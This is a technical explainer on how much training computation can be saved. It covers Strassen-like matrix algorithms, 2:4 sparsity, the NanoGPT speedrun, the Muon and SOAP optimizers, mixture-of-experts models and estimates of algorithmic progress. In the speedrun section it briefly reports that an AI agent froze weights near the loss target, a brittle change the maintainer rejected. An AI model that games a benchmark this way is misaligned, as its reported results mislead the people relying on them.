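Larger clusters and faster links don't change the amount of arithmetic in a training run. The rule C = 6ND assumes that chips multiply matrices by the schoolbook method, which takes n³ multiplications for two n×n matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that fewer are enough, and his method gives the same result apart from rounding. Chips can also skip multiplications by zero, but this usually means changing the model so that it contains more zeros.

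### Strassen's seven products

Cut each matrix into four equal blocks. The ordinary method needs eight block products for C = AB, two for each block of the result, such as C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁. Strassen's method needs seven:

| Product | Add to | Subtract from |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂) | C₁₁, C₂₂ | – |
| M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁ | C₂₁ | C₂₂ |
| M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) | C₁₂, C₂₂ | – |
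| M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁) | C₁₁, C₂₁ | – |
| M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂ | C₁₂ | C₁₁ |
| M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂) | C₂₂ | – |
| M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂) | C₁₁ | – |

For example, C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅ = A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the correct answer, A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂.

Each of the seven products is itself a matrix product, so the same trick works again inside it. Every halving of the block size multiplies the number of products by 7 instead of 8. An n×n matrix allows log₂ n halvings, which gives

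7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.807

multiplications in total. With r levels, the ideal speedup is (8/7)^r, or 1.14x for one level, 1.31x for two and 1.49x for three. For matrices as wide as those in Llama 3.1 405B (16,384, or 2¹⁴), all 14 levels would cut the number of multiplications 6.5-fold.

### Where the saving goes

Strassen's method also needs 18 additions or subtractions of blocks per level. Even so, it takes fewer total operations than standard multiplication for matrices as small as 16×16 (Pogue and Nicolici, *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures*, 2025). But in the CPU and GPU studies they list, matrices had to be about 900 to 20,000 wide before the method saved any time. *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS* (2018) puts the crossover for 32-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's V100 at a width of 1,536 for one level and 7,680 for two.

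The extra additions are slow because they are memory-bound and matrix units can't help much with them. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FalconGEMM*, derive a condition for when the method is worthwhile. For an M×K matrix times a K×N matrix, one level saves an eighth of the 2MNK operations. To form the block sums, the chip reads four blocks of each input and writes seven, so it moves 11/4 = 2.75 times as many numbers as the input contains. The method saves time if

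(2MNK / 8) / (2.75MK + 2.75NK + MN) > peak throughput / memory bandwidth

with the bandwidth in numbers per second. For square matrices the left side is n/26. The right side is 590 for an H100 in BF16, so n must be more than about 15,000. For the H20, a version of the chip for the Chinese market with about a seventh of the arithmetic and faster memory, it is only 74, and n must be more than about 1,900.

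This difference matters because several of the recent tests used the H20. For one chip's share of a wide layer in Meta's run, with 8,192 tokens, the left side is 309. By this formula, Strassen's method would make that product about 10% faster on an H20 but 11% slower on an H100. The formula probably underestimates the speed of the best software, since it assumes that the chip can't do arithmetic while it forms the sums.

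| Test | Chip and format | Gain over ordinary kernels |
|---|---|---|
| *FalconGEMM*, 960 matrix shapes with 512 to 20,480 rows | H20, BF16 | 7.5% on average |
| *FalconGEMM*, same shapes | H20, FP8 | 7.6% on average |
| *FalconGEMM*, same shapes | A100, FP32 | 11.8% on average |
| SubCuber, one level | A100 and H200, 16 and 32 bits | up to 12% |
| SubCuber, two levels | A100 and H200, 16 and 32 bits | up to 22% |

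*Compiling Strassen-like Matrix Multiplication Algorithms to Fast CUDA Kernels* (Jangda, 2026) presents SubCuber, a compiler designed to overlap the memory traffic with arithmetic. SubCuber made the matrix products in Llama 3 405B up to 16% faster for inference. This is the most relevant result for training because the H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100, although 16% is the best case, not the average.

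In inference, software can also add up the blocks of the weight matrices in advance. Zhu and colleagues did this and processed prompts 12.2% faster on average on the H20 in BF16. In training, the weights change at every step, so the chip would have to compute those sums again for each batch. The product that computes the weight gradient doesn't involve the weights, so both of its inputs are new every time.

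The energy saving is small too. Arithmetic takes an estimated 21–54% of an H100's power, so cutting it by an eighth would save 3–7%, before subtracting the energy used by the additional traffic. In one version of *FalconGEMM*, the traffic pushed the H20 to its power limit and lowered its clock from 1.80 to 1.61 GHz.

### Rounding errors

Strassen's method relies on terms cancelling exactly, but a chip rounds the block sums before it multiplies them. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8*, estimate how much error this adds. For each product, they multiply three counts: the blocks in its first factor, the blocks in its second factor and the blocks of the result that use it. M₁ gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the other six products give 4 each, for a total of 32. The ordinary method has eight products that give 1 each, for a total of 8. The expected squared error is proportional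 to the total, so it is four times as large with Strassen's method, and the typical error is twice as large.

Strassen's method has many variants with other coefficients, but Xie and colleagues proved that by this measure none can have less than 5/3 of the ordinary error. The factors multiply with each level, so two levels give 4 times the error, or 2.8 times with the best variant. Each doubling of the rounding error loses roughly one bit of the mantissa. BF16 has only seven, so the method gives up some of the precision that was supposed to stay fixed.

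The errors also let information flow backwards through a text. Each row of one input matrix represents a token, so Strassen's block sums add early tokens to later ones. If the later ones don't cancel completely, they affect the outputs for the earlier ones. Xie, Xie and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), using 8-bit floating point and a 14-billion-parameter model. Changing only text that the model wasn't supposed to see yet changed its answers to 4–10% of 240 multiple-choice questions, even with variants that scored about as well as the original model, including *FalconGEMM*. The effect could be worse in training, because the later rows contain the tokens that the model is learning to predict. The tests covered only finished models, so it's unclear whether a model would learn to use the leaked information.

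Integers avoid the problem because their sums don't round, but the sums must still fit into 8 bits. With two levels, a sum can contain four numbers, so each is limited to 31 instead of 127, which again loses two bits. On an H20, the one-level kernels in *Beyond Accuracy* were 1.09 to 1.12 times as fast as ordinary 8-bit integer kernels, and the two-level kernels were 1.16 to 1.23 times as fast. The first two-level version was 28 times slower than the ordinary method, mostly because it formed the sums inside the kernel and split the work into pieces too short for the matrix units. In a complete serving system, one level raised throughput by 1.2–5.6% over the usual 8-bit floating-point software.

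### Building the method into a chip

A chip could compute the sums as data moves to the multipliers, so that the sums need no extra time or memory traffic. Pogue and Nicolici built such a design on an FPGA, using seven small systolic arrays instead of eight for one level and 49 instead of 64 for two. With 16-bit integers and two levels, it needed 882 multiplier blocks instead of 1,152. The clock was 7% slower, so throughput per multiplier block rose by 22% rather than 31%. The design worked for matrices as small as 24×24.

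This gain probably wouldn't carry over to a custom chip. The sum of two 16-bit numbers needs 17 bits, which that FPGA's multipliers can handle because they already accept 18. On a custom chip, a 17-bit multiplier would be about (17/16)² = 1.13 times as large as a 16-bit one, so seven of them would take up as much space as 7.9 ordinary ones, nearly as much as the original eight. BF16 has eight significant bits, and keeping just one more would make seven multipliers larger than the original eight.

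An older trick saves more. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd noticed that

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The last two terms depend on only one matrix each, so the chip can compute them once and reuse them for a whole row or column. That leaves one multiplication where there were two. Pogue and Nicolici combined this with two levels of Strassen's method and got the equivalent of 1.93 ordinary multiplications per multiplier per clock cycle on the image-recognition network ResNet-152, in 8-bit integers. The trick suits integers, which take very little circuitry to add. It requires adding weights to activations (the numbers that pass between layers), and in floating point, if one is much larger than the other, rounding discards most of the smaller one.

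### Algorithms found by machines

Computers have since found many more schemes like Strassen's. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from 2022, treated the search as a game and found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one with 76 multiplications instead of 100. It also multiplied two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, the record was still 49, which comes from using Strassen's method twice.

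In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4x4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. A complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so this did not directly help training. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

Going from 49 to 48 saves only 2%. Used recursively, the scheme has an exponent of log₄ 48 = 2.792 instead of 2.807, but it needs many additions. One version, in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), takes about 9.875 × n^2.792 operations in total. Strassen's original takes about 7 × n^2.807, so the new one takes fewer only if

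n^0.0149 > 9.875 / 7

or for matrices more than 11 billion numbers wide. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) lowers the constant to 7.375, with 204 additions and other cheap operations per 4×4 product. This version beats Strassen's original at small sizes. But Winograd also improved Strassen's method, reducing the 18 additions to 15 and the constant to 6, and compared with that, the crossover is at a width of about a million. The largest dimension in Llama 3.1 405B's layers is 53,248.

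The best exponent known in theory is much lower, at about 2.37. It is as if each halving took 5.2 products instead of seven, although mathematicians proved long ago that two 2×2 matrices of blocks can't be multiplied with fewer than seven. The lower number is possible because it is a limit. *Asymptotic Rank Speedup Theorems, Revisited* (2026) defines the relevant quantity as

lim R(Tᵏ)^(1/k) as k → ∞

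where R(Tᵏ) is the number of multiplications needed for the k-th power of a small problem T. If T is the product of 2×2 matrices, its k-th power is the product of matrices 2ᵏ wide. The saving per halving approaches its limit only as k grows, and the proofs leave room for enormous constant factors. If an algorithm took a million times n^2.37 operations, it would overtake the ordinary method at a width of around a billion, where a single matrix in BF16 would fill about two exabytes.

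### Skipping half of the weights

Skipping multiplications by zero has a larger nominal gain. NVIDIA's chips support a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The chip stores only the other two weights and their positions, and does half the multiplications. The pattern is regular enough that every part of the matrix unit gets the same amount of work.

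Actual speedups depend on matrix size and the chip. On a B200, *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports speedups of up to 2x with many tokens at a time, but sometimes a slowdown with few. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) found speedups of 1.3x to 1.7x in 8-bit floating point for layers processing a prompt, and 1.4x in NVIDIA's 4-bit format. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) found a median speedup of only 1.06x on the MI300A.

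Setting half of a finished model's weights to zero also damages it. In the MI300A study, removing the smallest weights raised perplexity from 6.4 to 231. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) More training can repair most of the damage. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, a retrained sparse version of Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as the dense one on school mathematics. Removing fewer weights does less harm. *SlideSparse* (2026) keeps six of every eight weights and splits them into overlapping 2:4 groups that existing chips can process. One model retained 95% of its accuracy without retraining, and inference with another became 1.33 times as fast, the most that removing a quarter of the multiplications can achieve.

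For inference, a laboratory chooses the zeros once and benefits for as long as it uses the model. *CAST* (2025), for example, trains models to be sparse, and its speedups of 1.40x to 2.09x are for generating text afterwards. In training, sparse weights help with at most two of the three products for each weight matrix, because the product for the weight gradient doesn't use the weights. The other product in the backward pass uses the matrix transposed, and a pattern that holds along the rows doesn't generally hold along the columns. If all three products take equally long, doubling the speed of the forward product alone makes the set

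1 / (2/3 + 1/6) = 1.2 times as fast.

A pattern that works in both directions raises this to 1.5 times, or to 1.29 times if the kernels gain 1.5x instead of 2x.

The zeros must also move as the weights change. On the MI300A, the ordinary method was faster in all 43 cases where the chip had to compress the weights for every product. This is less of a problem in large training runs, where the weights stay the same for a whole batch. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) found that compression took negligible time for this reason. It measured a speedup of about 1.5x for individual products. It also calculated, without training such a model, that a model with 405 billion parameters would train 1.2 times as fast if every product in its feed-forward blocks (the wide layers that hold most of the weights) were sparse.

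Another option is to make the activations sparse. Some models use the squared ReLU function, which turns every negative activation into zero. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on 63 billion tokens and reported a perplexity of 2.652, compared with 2.651 for the dense version, though these numbers look like losses. Without reordering the tokens, training got stuck at 2.919, and leaving one set of activations dense in the backward pass made it diverge. The run only simulated sparsity on ordinary hardware, so it didn't finish any sooner, but separate tests of the kernels showed speedups of up to 1.3x.

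A simpler alternative to sparse weights is a dense model with half as many parameters. It also needs half as many multiplications, and it runs at full speed on any chip. A 2:4 model is therefore worth training only if it is better than that smaller model by enough to make up for a speedup of 1.5x instead of 2x. Mixture-of-experts models avoid the hardware problem by skipping whole blocks of weights at a time.

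### Zeros in arbitrary places

Unstructured sparsity lets any weight be zero, which usually harms a model less than a fixed pattern with the same number of zeros. But a GPU's matrix units are fast because they process full blocks in a fixed order. If the zeros are irregular, the GPU has to use its ordinary arithmetic units or multiply the zeros anyway. An H100 is about 15 times as fast with its matrix units as without them, so about 93% of the weights would have to be zero for the ordinary units to match the speed of multiplying everything on the matrix units.

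A chip designed for unstructured sparsity would need circuits that find the matching numbers in both inputs, send each product to the right sum, and spread the work evenly across the multipliers. It would also have to store the position of every nonzero weight. These additions take area and energy, and the chip also reuses each number less often after fetching it. Cerebras builds chips with small cores that can skip individual zeros and have their own memory close by. This design suits irregular work better, but it is very different from a GPU's.

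### Gains in real training runs

No laboratory seems to have published a large language model training run that any of these methods made faster.

| Method | Nominal gain | Measured on individual products | Shown in a large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, one level | 1.14x | up to 1.12x | None |
| Strassen, two levels | 1.31x | up to about 1.23x | None |
| 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications | 1.33x | – | None |
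| 2:4 sparse weights | 2x | 1.06x to 2x | None (1.2x calculated for 405 billion parameters) |
| 2:4 sparse activations | 2x | up to 1.3x | None (same loss in a small imitation run) |
| Unstructured sparsity | 10x with 90% zeros | – | None |

Even if a method worked as well in training as in these tests, it would speed up only the matrix products, which took about half of the time in Meta's run. Speeding up every product by 1.12x would have made the run about 6% faster. Using weights with a 2:4 pattern in both directions, with a speedup of 1.29x, would have made it about 12% faster, if the model had turned out equally good.

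## How much can better training algorithms save on the same hardware?

Strassen's method and sparse weights slightly reduce the computation in each matrix product. A better training algorithm can save much more, because it needs fewer products to reach the same model quality.

There is no known limit on how much computation better training algorithms can save. The limits on chips and kernels apply to a fixed computation. A multiply-add takes some minimum energy, and Hong and Kung proved how much data a standard matrix product has to move. But nobody has proved a minimum number of matrix products for training a model of a given quality, apart from trivial minimums such as having to read a fact once to learn it. So the best available evidence is how much computation people have saved so far.

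### The NanoGPT speedrun

The closest thing to a controlled experiment is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28, and the shortest time wins. They can change the model, the optimizer, the batch size and the code, but not the training text. The competition started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which in May 2024 took 45 minutes to match the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019.

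Two years later, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described a record of 81.2 seconds. The latest record seems to be 77.5 seconds, which is 35 times as fast as Karpathy's program. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* attributes that time to an automated research system from the company Recursive, and puts the best human time at 79.7 seconds.

Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the competition's log up to the 23rd record, a run of just under three minutes in May 2025. Dividing each record time by the next gives the speedup from each change. The grouping below is approximate because many records combined several changes.

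| Type of change | Examples | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | New activation function, extra connections between layers | 3.1x |
| Attention and sequence length | Longer sequences, with each token attending only to a limited window | 1.7x |
| Learning rate and position encoding | One record that changed both | 1.4x |
| Optimizer | Muon | 1.4x |
| Software and kernels | Newer PyTorch, Muon's work spread over all chips | 1.3x |
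| Number formats | BF16 activations, 8-bit output layer | 1.14x |
| Batch size | Smaller batches | 1.02x |
| Product | | 15.5x |

Dividing the total of 35x by the 1.14x from number formats leaves about 31x. Later records may have lowered the precision of some other numbers, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that no record after the 19th contributed more than 8%. Two more format changes of 8% each would still leave about 26x.

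Very little of this speedup came from using the chips more efficiently. Karpathy's program processed 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes, or 3.7 million per second. That is about 35% of the eight chips' BF16 peak by the 6ND rule, so perfect utilization could have made it at most 2.9 times as fast. The three-minute version processed 4.1 million tokens per second, only 10% more, but it needed just 0.73 billion tokens. Hans Gundlach also estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that everything other than reduced computation contributed only about 1.1x. The software gains in the table are larger than that, but they seem to have mostly compensated for changes that made each step slower, such as Muon's extra computation.

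### Why a small model may overstate the saving

Karpathy's starting point was easy to beat because it followed a 2019 design. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together gave a 31x speedup, by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from published work or existing software contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing ideas contributed 3.0x, and ideas invented for the speedrun contributed 1.6x. A leading laboratory would already have been using many of the published techniques, so it would have gained far less than 31x from the same list.

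The gains also have to hold for larger models. On the speedrun's second track, which trains a 350-million-parameter model, the time fell from 5.8 hours to 24.5 minutes by April 2025, a factor of 14 and almost the same as on the small track at the time. The evidence at 1.5 billion parameters is weaker. An October 2024 version of the code cut the cost of training a model of that size from $576 to $233, a factor of 2.5, when the small model already trained at least 3.4 times as fast as at the start. The two figures use different measures of quality, so the larger model may not really have gained less. Llama 3.1 405B is 270 times as large as the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and nobody has run the comparison at that size.

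Some of the tricks probably work only for this competition. Gundlach notes that the speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, doesn't expect all of them to scale. Contestants have also tuned the learning rate and other settings to one loss target. When METR had AI agents work on the 78th record, one agent's changes included freezing some weights once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The speedrun's maintainer considered this too brittle to accept.

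Good ideas can also fail in a short competition. In djdumpling's experiments, several newer optimizers failed because they rely on averages that take a long time to build up. One averages over tens of thousands of steps, while the whole run takes fewer than 1,500. Starting with short sequences and lengthening them later saved time on each step, but the software had to recompile at every change of length, which cancelled the savings. Neither problem would matter much in a run that lasted for months.

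Speedrun contributors don't seem to be running out of ideas yet. METR concluded from interviews with contributors and an AI model's estimates that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and that this had hardly changed since the 19th record. At that rate, halving the training time again would take about 69 such improvements and cost around $170,000, though METR doubts that the rate would stay constant over a wider range. AI agents working alone have added little so far. The best one, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster with up to $10,000 to spend.

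### Muon, SOAP and a well-tuned AdamW

Muon is the speedrun's most successful export. According to METR, two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted it.

The usual optimizer, AdamW, treats each parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient and divides it by the typical size of recent gradients. Muon instead works on a whole weight matrix. It also keeps a running average of the gradients, and any such matrix G can be written as

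G = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain a set of directions and Σ says how strong each one is. Muon replaces this with UVᵀ, which makes all the directions equally strong, so that a few strong ones don't dominate the update. Computing U and V exactly would take too long. Muon approximates the result by scaling the matrix down and then repeating this step five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

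Each round changes a direction's strength from s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, directions that started at 0.01 and 0.1 are both at about 0.7.

For an n×n matrix, the five rounds take about 30n³ FLOP. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B FLOP, so Muon increases the computation by a fraction 5n/B. For Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, the increase is 0.5%. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explains that AdamW still handles the embeddings, the output layer and any parameters that don't form a matrix. SOAP, another recent optimizer, finds the main directions of recent gradients and applies an AdamW-like rule along them, which takes more time and memory than Muon.

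Several papers claimed that Muon needs only half as much computation as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 carefully tuned optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and found much smaller gains. One reason is that earlier comparisons often tuned AdamW poorly. Kimi's developers, for example, reported a twofold gain over AdamW with a notably low learning rate. With good tuning, SOAP was 1.2 to 1.3 times as efficient as AdamW at 300 and 520 million parameters. The advantage of the best optimizers fell from 1.4x for the smallest models to 1.1x for the largest.

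A later comparison also shows the advantage shrinking. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) lists each optimizer's final loss, its time per step and what appears to be the time it took to match AdamW's final loss. Dividing the time to match AdamW by the time per step gives the number of steps each optimizer needed.

| Compared with AdamW | 124 million parameters | 350 million | 760 million |
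|---|---|---|---|
| Muon: reduction in final loss | 0.057 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| SOAP: reduction in final loss | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| Muon: saving in steps | 1.21x | 1.18x | 1.09x |
| SOAP: saving in steps | 1.28x | 1.18x | 1.07x |
| Muon: speedup in time | 1.04x | 1.03x | 0.95x |
| SOAP: speedup in time | 0.74x | 0.67x | 0.47x |

Both optimizers reached a lower loss than AdamW at every size, but their slower steps cancelled the gain. Muon's steps took about 15% longer than AdamW's, and SOAP's took up to 2.3 times as long. That much overhead is avoidable, since the speedrun's developers measured less than 2% for Muon. The formula above suggests even less with the large batches of a frontier run.

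Saving steps is also easier than saving time. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on a version of the speedrun that fixes the model and the data and counts only steps. The number to beat was initially 3,500 steps. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 2,726, the best result in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Changes to the optimizer alone thus cut the number of steps by a factor of 1.28, but training time would fall by less if each step took longer.

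Muon and SOAP seem to keep some advantage over AdamW at large scale. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained multi-billion-parameter models at NVIDIA on trillions of tokens, and both optimizers consistently beat AdamW. Both also worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, a size at which AdamW got worse. Larger batches could shorten a run on a very large cluster even if they saved no computation. For a frontier run on a fixed cluster, a speedup of 1.1 to 1.3 times over a well-tuned AdamW is probably a reasonable guess.

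### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have saved much more. They replace each of a transformer's wide layers with many separate networks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores every expert, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. The model then adds their outputs, weighted by the scores. This keeps the computation per token small, while the model can store what it learns in all of its parameters.

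Mixture-of-experts models save widely varying amounts of computation in controlled comparisons with dense models. In 2021, researchers at Meta found that they matched dense models with about a quarter of the computation at modest training budgets, but that the savings shrank at larger budgets. In 2025, Ant Group trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, and the mixture-of-experts model took a seventh of the computation.

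The saving in time is smaller. OLMoE, a 2024 paper from the Allen Institute for AI, compared a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion were active. The mixture-of-experts model needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same quality. But each chip processed 23,600 tokens per second, compared with 37,500 for the dense model, because the additional parameters took up memory and had to be moved. Training to the same quality was therefore about 1.9 times as fast.

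DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By 6ND, that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on most benchmarks. Training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama. Mixture of experts explains only part of this 11-fold difference, because better data, other changes to the model and 8-bit arithmetic also contributed.

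Most large training runs now use this design, so a lab can't get the same saving again. It can use more experts and activate a smaller share of them, but that makes it even harder to keep the chips busy.

### How fast have algorithms improved?

Estimates of the overall rate of improvement range from 1.6x to 60x a year, mostly because they measure different things.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and coauthors. The paper uses results for 103 transformers and 127 older language models to fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and the year. The formula treats a year of progress as equivalent to multiplying the parameters and the data by fixed factors, so progress can be expressed as a saving in computation. The paper estimates that the computation needed for a given loss halved about every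 eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months (5.3x to 1.8x a year). In MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, Ho says that the formula is hard to fit because good data is lacking, and that it doesn't measure skills such as coding and mathematics.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. These innovations accounted for less than 10x. Others that they found in the literature accounted for less than another 10x, so more than 99% of the estimated factor was unexplained at small scale.

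Much of the missing gain appears only in larger models. Suppose that, above some minimum loss E, an old method and a new one improve with computation C as

old: loss − E = a × C^(−α)

new: loss − E = b × C^(−β)

To match a run of the new method with computation C, the old one needs a multiple of C that grows as

C^(β/α − 1)

The new method saves the same factor at every scale if the exponents are equal, and a larger factor on larger runs if β is larger than α. Gundlach and colleagues found that the saving grew with scale when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks common before 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Choosing Adam over SGD, an older optimizer, made about the same difference at every scale.

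With these growing gains included, better algorithms could account for a factor of 6,930 at the scale of the largest models, or 2.2x a year. For a training run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, Gundlach's later post gives 155x over the same 11 years, or 1.6x a year. Part of the apparent gain from better algorithms therefore depends on using more computation, and a laboratory whose hardware stays the same would miss that part.

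The speedrun results are consistent with the lower rate. Gundlach compared them with the original GPT-2 and found a gain of 1.6x a year with model size and data fixed, or about 2.2x including better data and better use of it. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that the cost of training the largest GPT-2 fell from $43,000 in 2019 to $73, or 2.5x a year, but that includes cheaper hardware. Gundlach estimates that computation became about 11 times cheaper per FLOP by 2024, but he uses the H100's sparse peak, and the dense peak makes it about 5.5 times. Dividing the total fall in cost by 5.5 leaves a factor of about 100, or 1.9x a year, for data, algorithms and utilization together.

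Two estimates from December 2025 are much higher. Ho and a different group of coauthors combined many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Their central estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given point on that scale fell by about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated a fall of 16x to 60x a year for catch-up progress, which measures the computation later models need to match an ability that an earlier model has already shown.

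| Estimate | What has to stay the same | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, compared with GPT-2 | Loss, model size and data | 1.6x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Loss | 2.2x |
| Ho and coauthors, 2024 | Loss | 2.8x |
| Ho and coauthors, 2025 | Score on combined benchmarks | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Ability that an earlier model has already reached | 16x to 60x |

Benchmark scores can rise faster than loss falls, because developers can choose data that resembles the tests and can train a finished model further on particular skills. These methods may save computation for someone who wants a model that writes code, even if the model predicts ordinary text no better. Developers who are catching up can also train on the outputs of stronger models, and they already know which approaches work. The first laboratory to reach an ability has neither advantage, so the 16x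 to 60x range is weak evidence of how much computation it could have saved.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources give similar rates: the eight-month halving, a guess of 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3x a year based on the falling prices of open models. But the first concerns loss, the second is a guess and the third involves the price of using a model, so they don't all measure the same thing. For training a model of fixed quality on fixed hardware, 1.6x to 3x a year seems the best supported range.

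### Could software gain twelve orders of magnitude?

Even 2x a year would add up to a thousandfold saving if it continued for a decade. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) argues that the eventual gain could be about a trillionfold. Forethought, a research group, calls the paper a rough research note.

The argument starts from the human brain, the one known system that learns much more efficiently than current models. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly 30 years (a billion seconds) at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Its March 2025 note assumes that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, a projection based on repeating the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, its training would be about 100,000 times less efficient than human learning.

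Humans are probably far from the best possible learners. They spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing new. The human brain also had to fit into a skull and run on food, and it evolved through blind search. Forethought uses an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

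A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Humans also learn from sight and touch, and they learn far fewer facts than Llama did, but a gap of more than 10,000-fold still suggests that much better learning algorithms exist.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by a factor of about 100 in either direction, because nobody knows how much of what neurons do matters for thinking. The gap also depends on which model is compared with the brain. Training Llama 3.1 405B took only 38 times as much computation as Forethought estimates for a human lifetime. The gap of five orders of magnitude assumes that a model needs 10²⁹ FLOP to match a human. If 10²⁷ were enough, the gap would be three orders of magnitude and the midpoint would fall to ten.

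It may also be unfair to count only one lifetime, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random numbers. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's connections. Much of what it provides must be something like a good learning algorithm, which researchers could in principle find without repeating evolution.

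The additional 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are the weakest part. No person or machine has learned that efficiently, so the number rests on judgement about how much room for improvement evolution left. It would also be strange if software saved a factor of 10¹² at every scale, because a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would then shrink to 10¹⁷, which one H100 could finish in under two minutes. By 6ND, that is enough to train a model with about 130 million parameters on 130 million tokens. Such a model could store only a tiny fraction of the knowledge in a large model, and most of that knowledge would be missing from its training data.

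This doesn't refute the estimate, because 6ND describes current networks, and a different design might store facts and look them up without using every parameter for every token. The gains might also appear only at large scale, as some of the transformer's did. Better software could then make a large cluster enormously more productive without ever making GPT-6 trainable on one chip. But the trillionfold figure wouldn't then describe how much faster a laboratory could train the same model, a narrower question than how capable a model it could train.

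If progress continued at present rates, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude would take 59 years at 1.6x a year or 25 years at 3x. Forethought mainly asks whether AI systems that do AI research could speed this up, but it estimates only how far those systems could take progress before reaching a limit, not how fast.

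## Could analog, optical or stacked hardware escape these limits?

The limits on energy and data movement assume digital transistors in ordinary packages, so hardware may have more room to improve than those limits suggest. A chip can also multiply with electric currents or light, and manufacturers can mount the same transistors closer to their memory and to each other. These designs often need extra manufacturing steps, such as adding layers of a new material. They still count as using the same process here if the transistors keep the same density, switching energy and speed.

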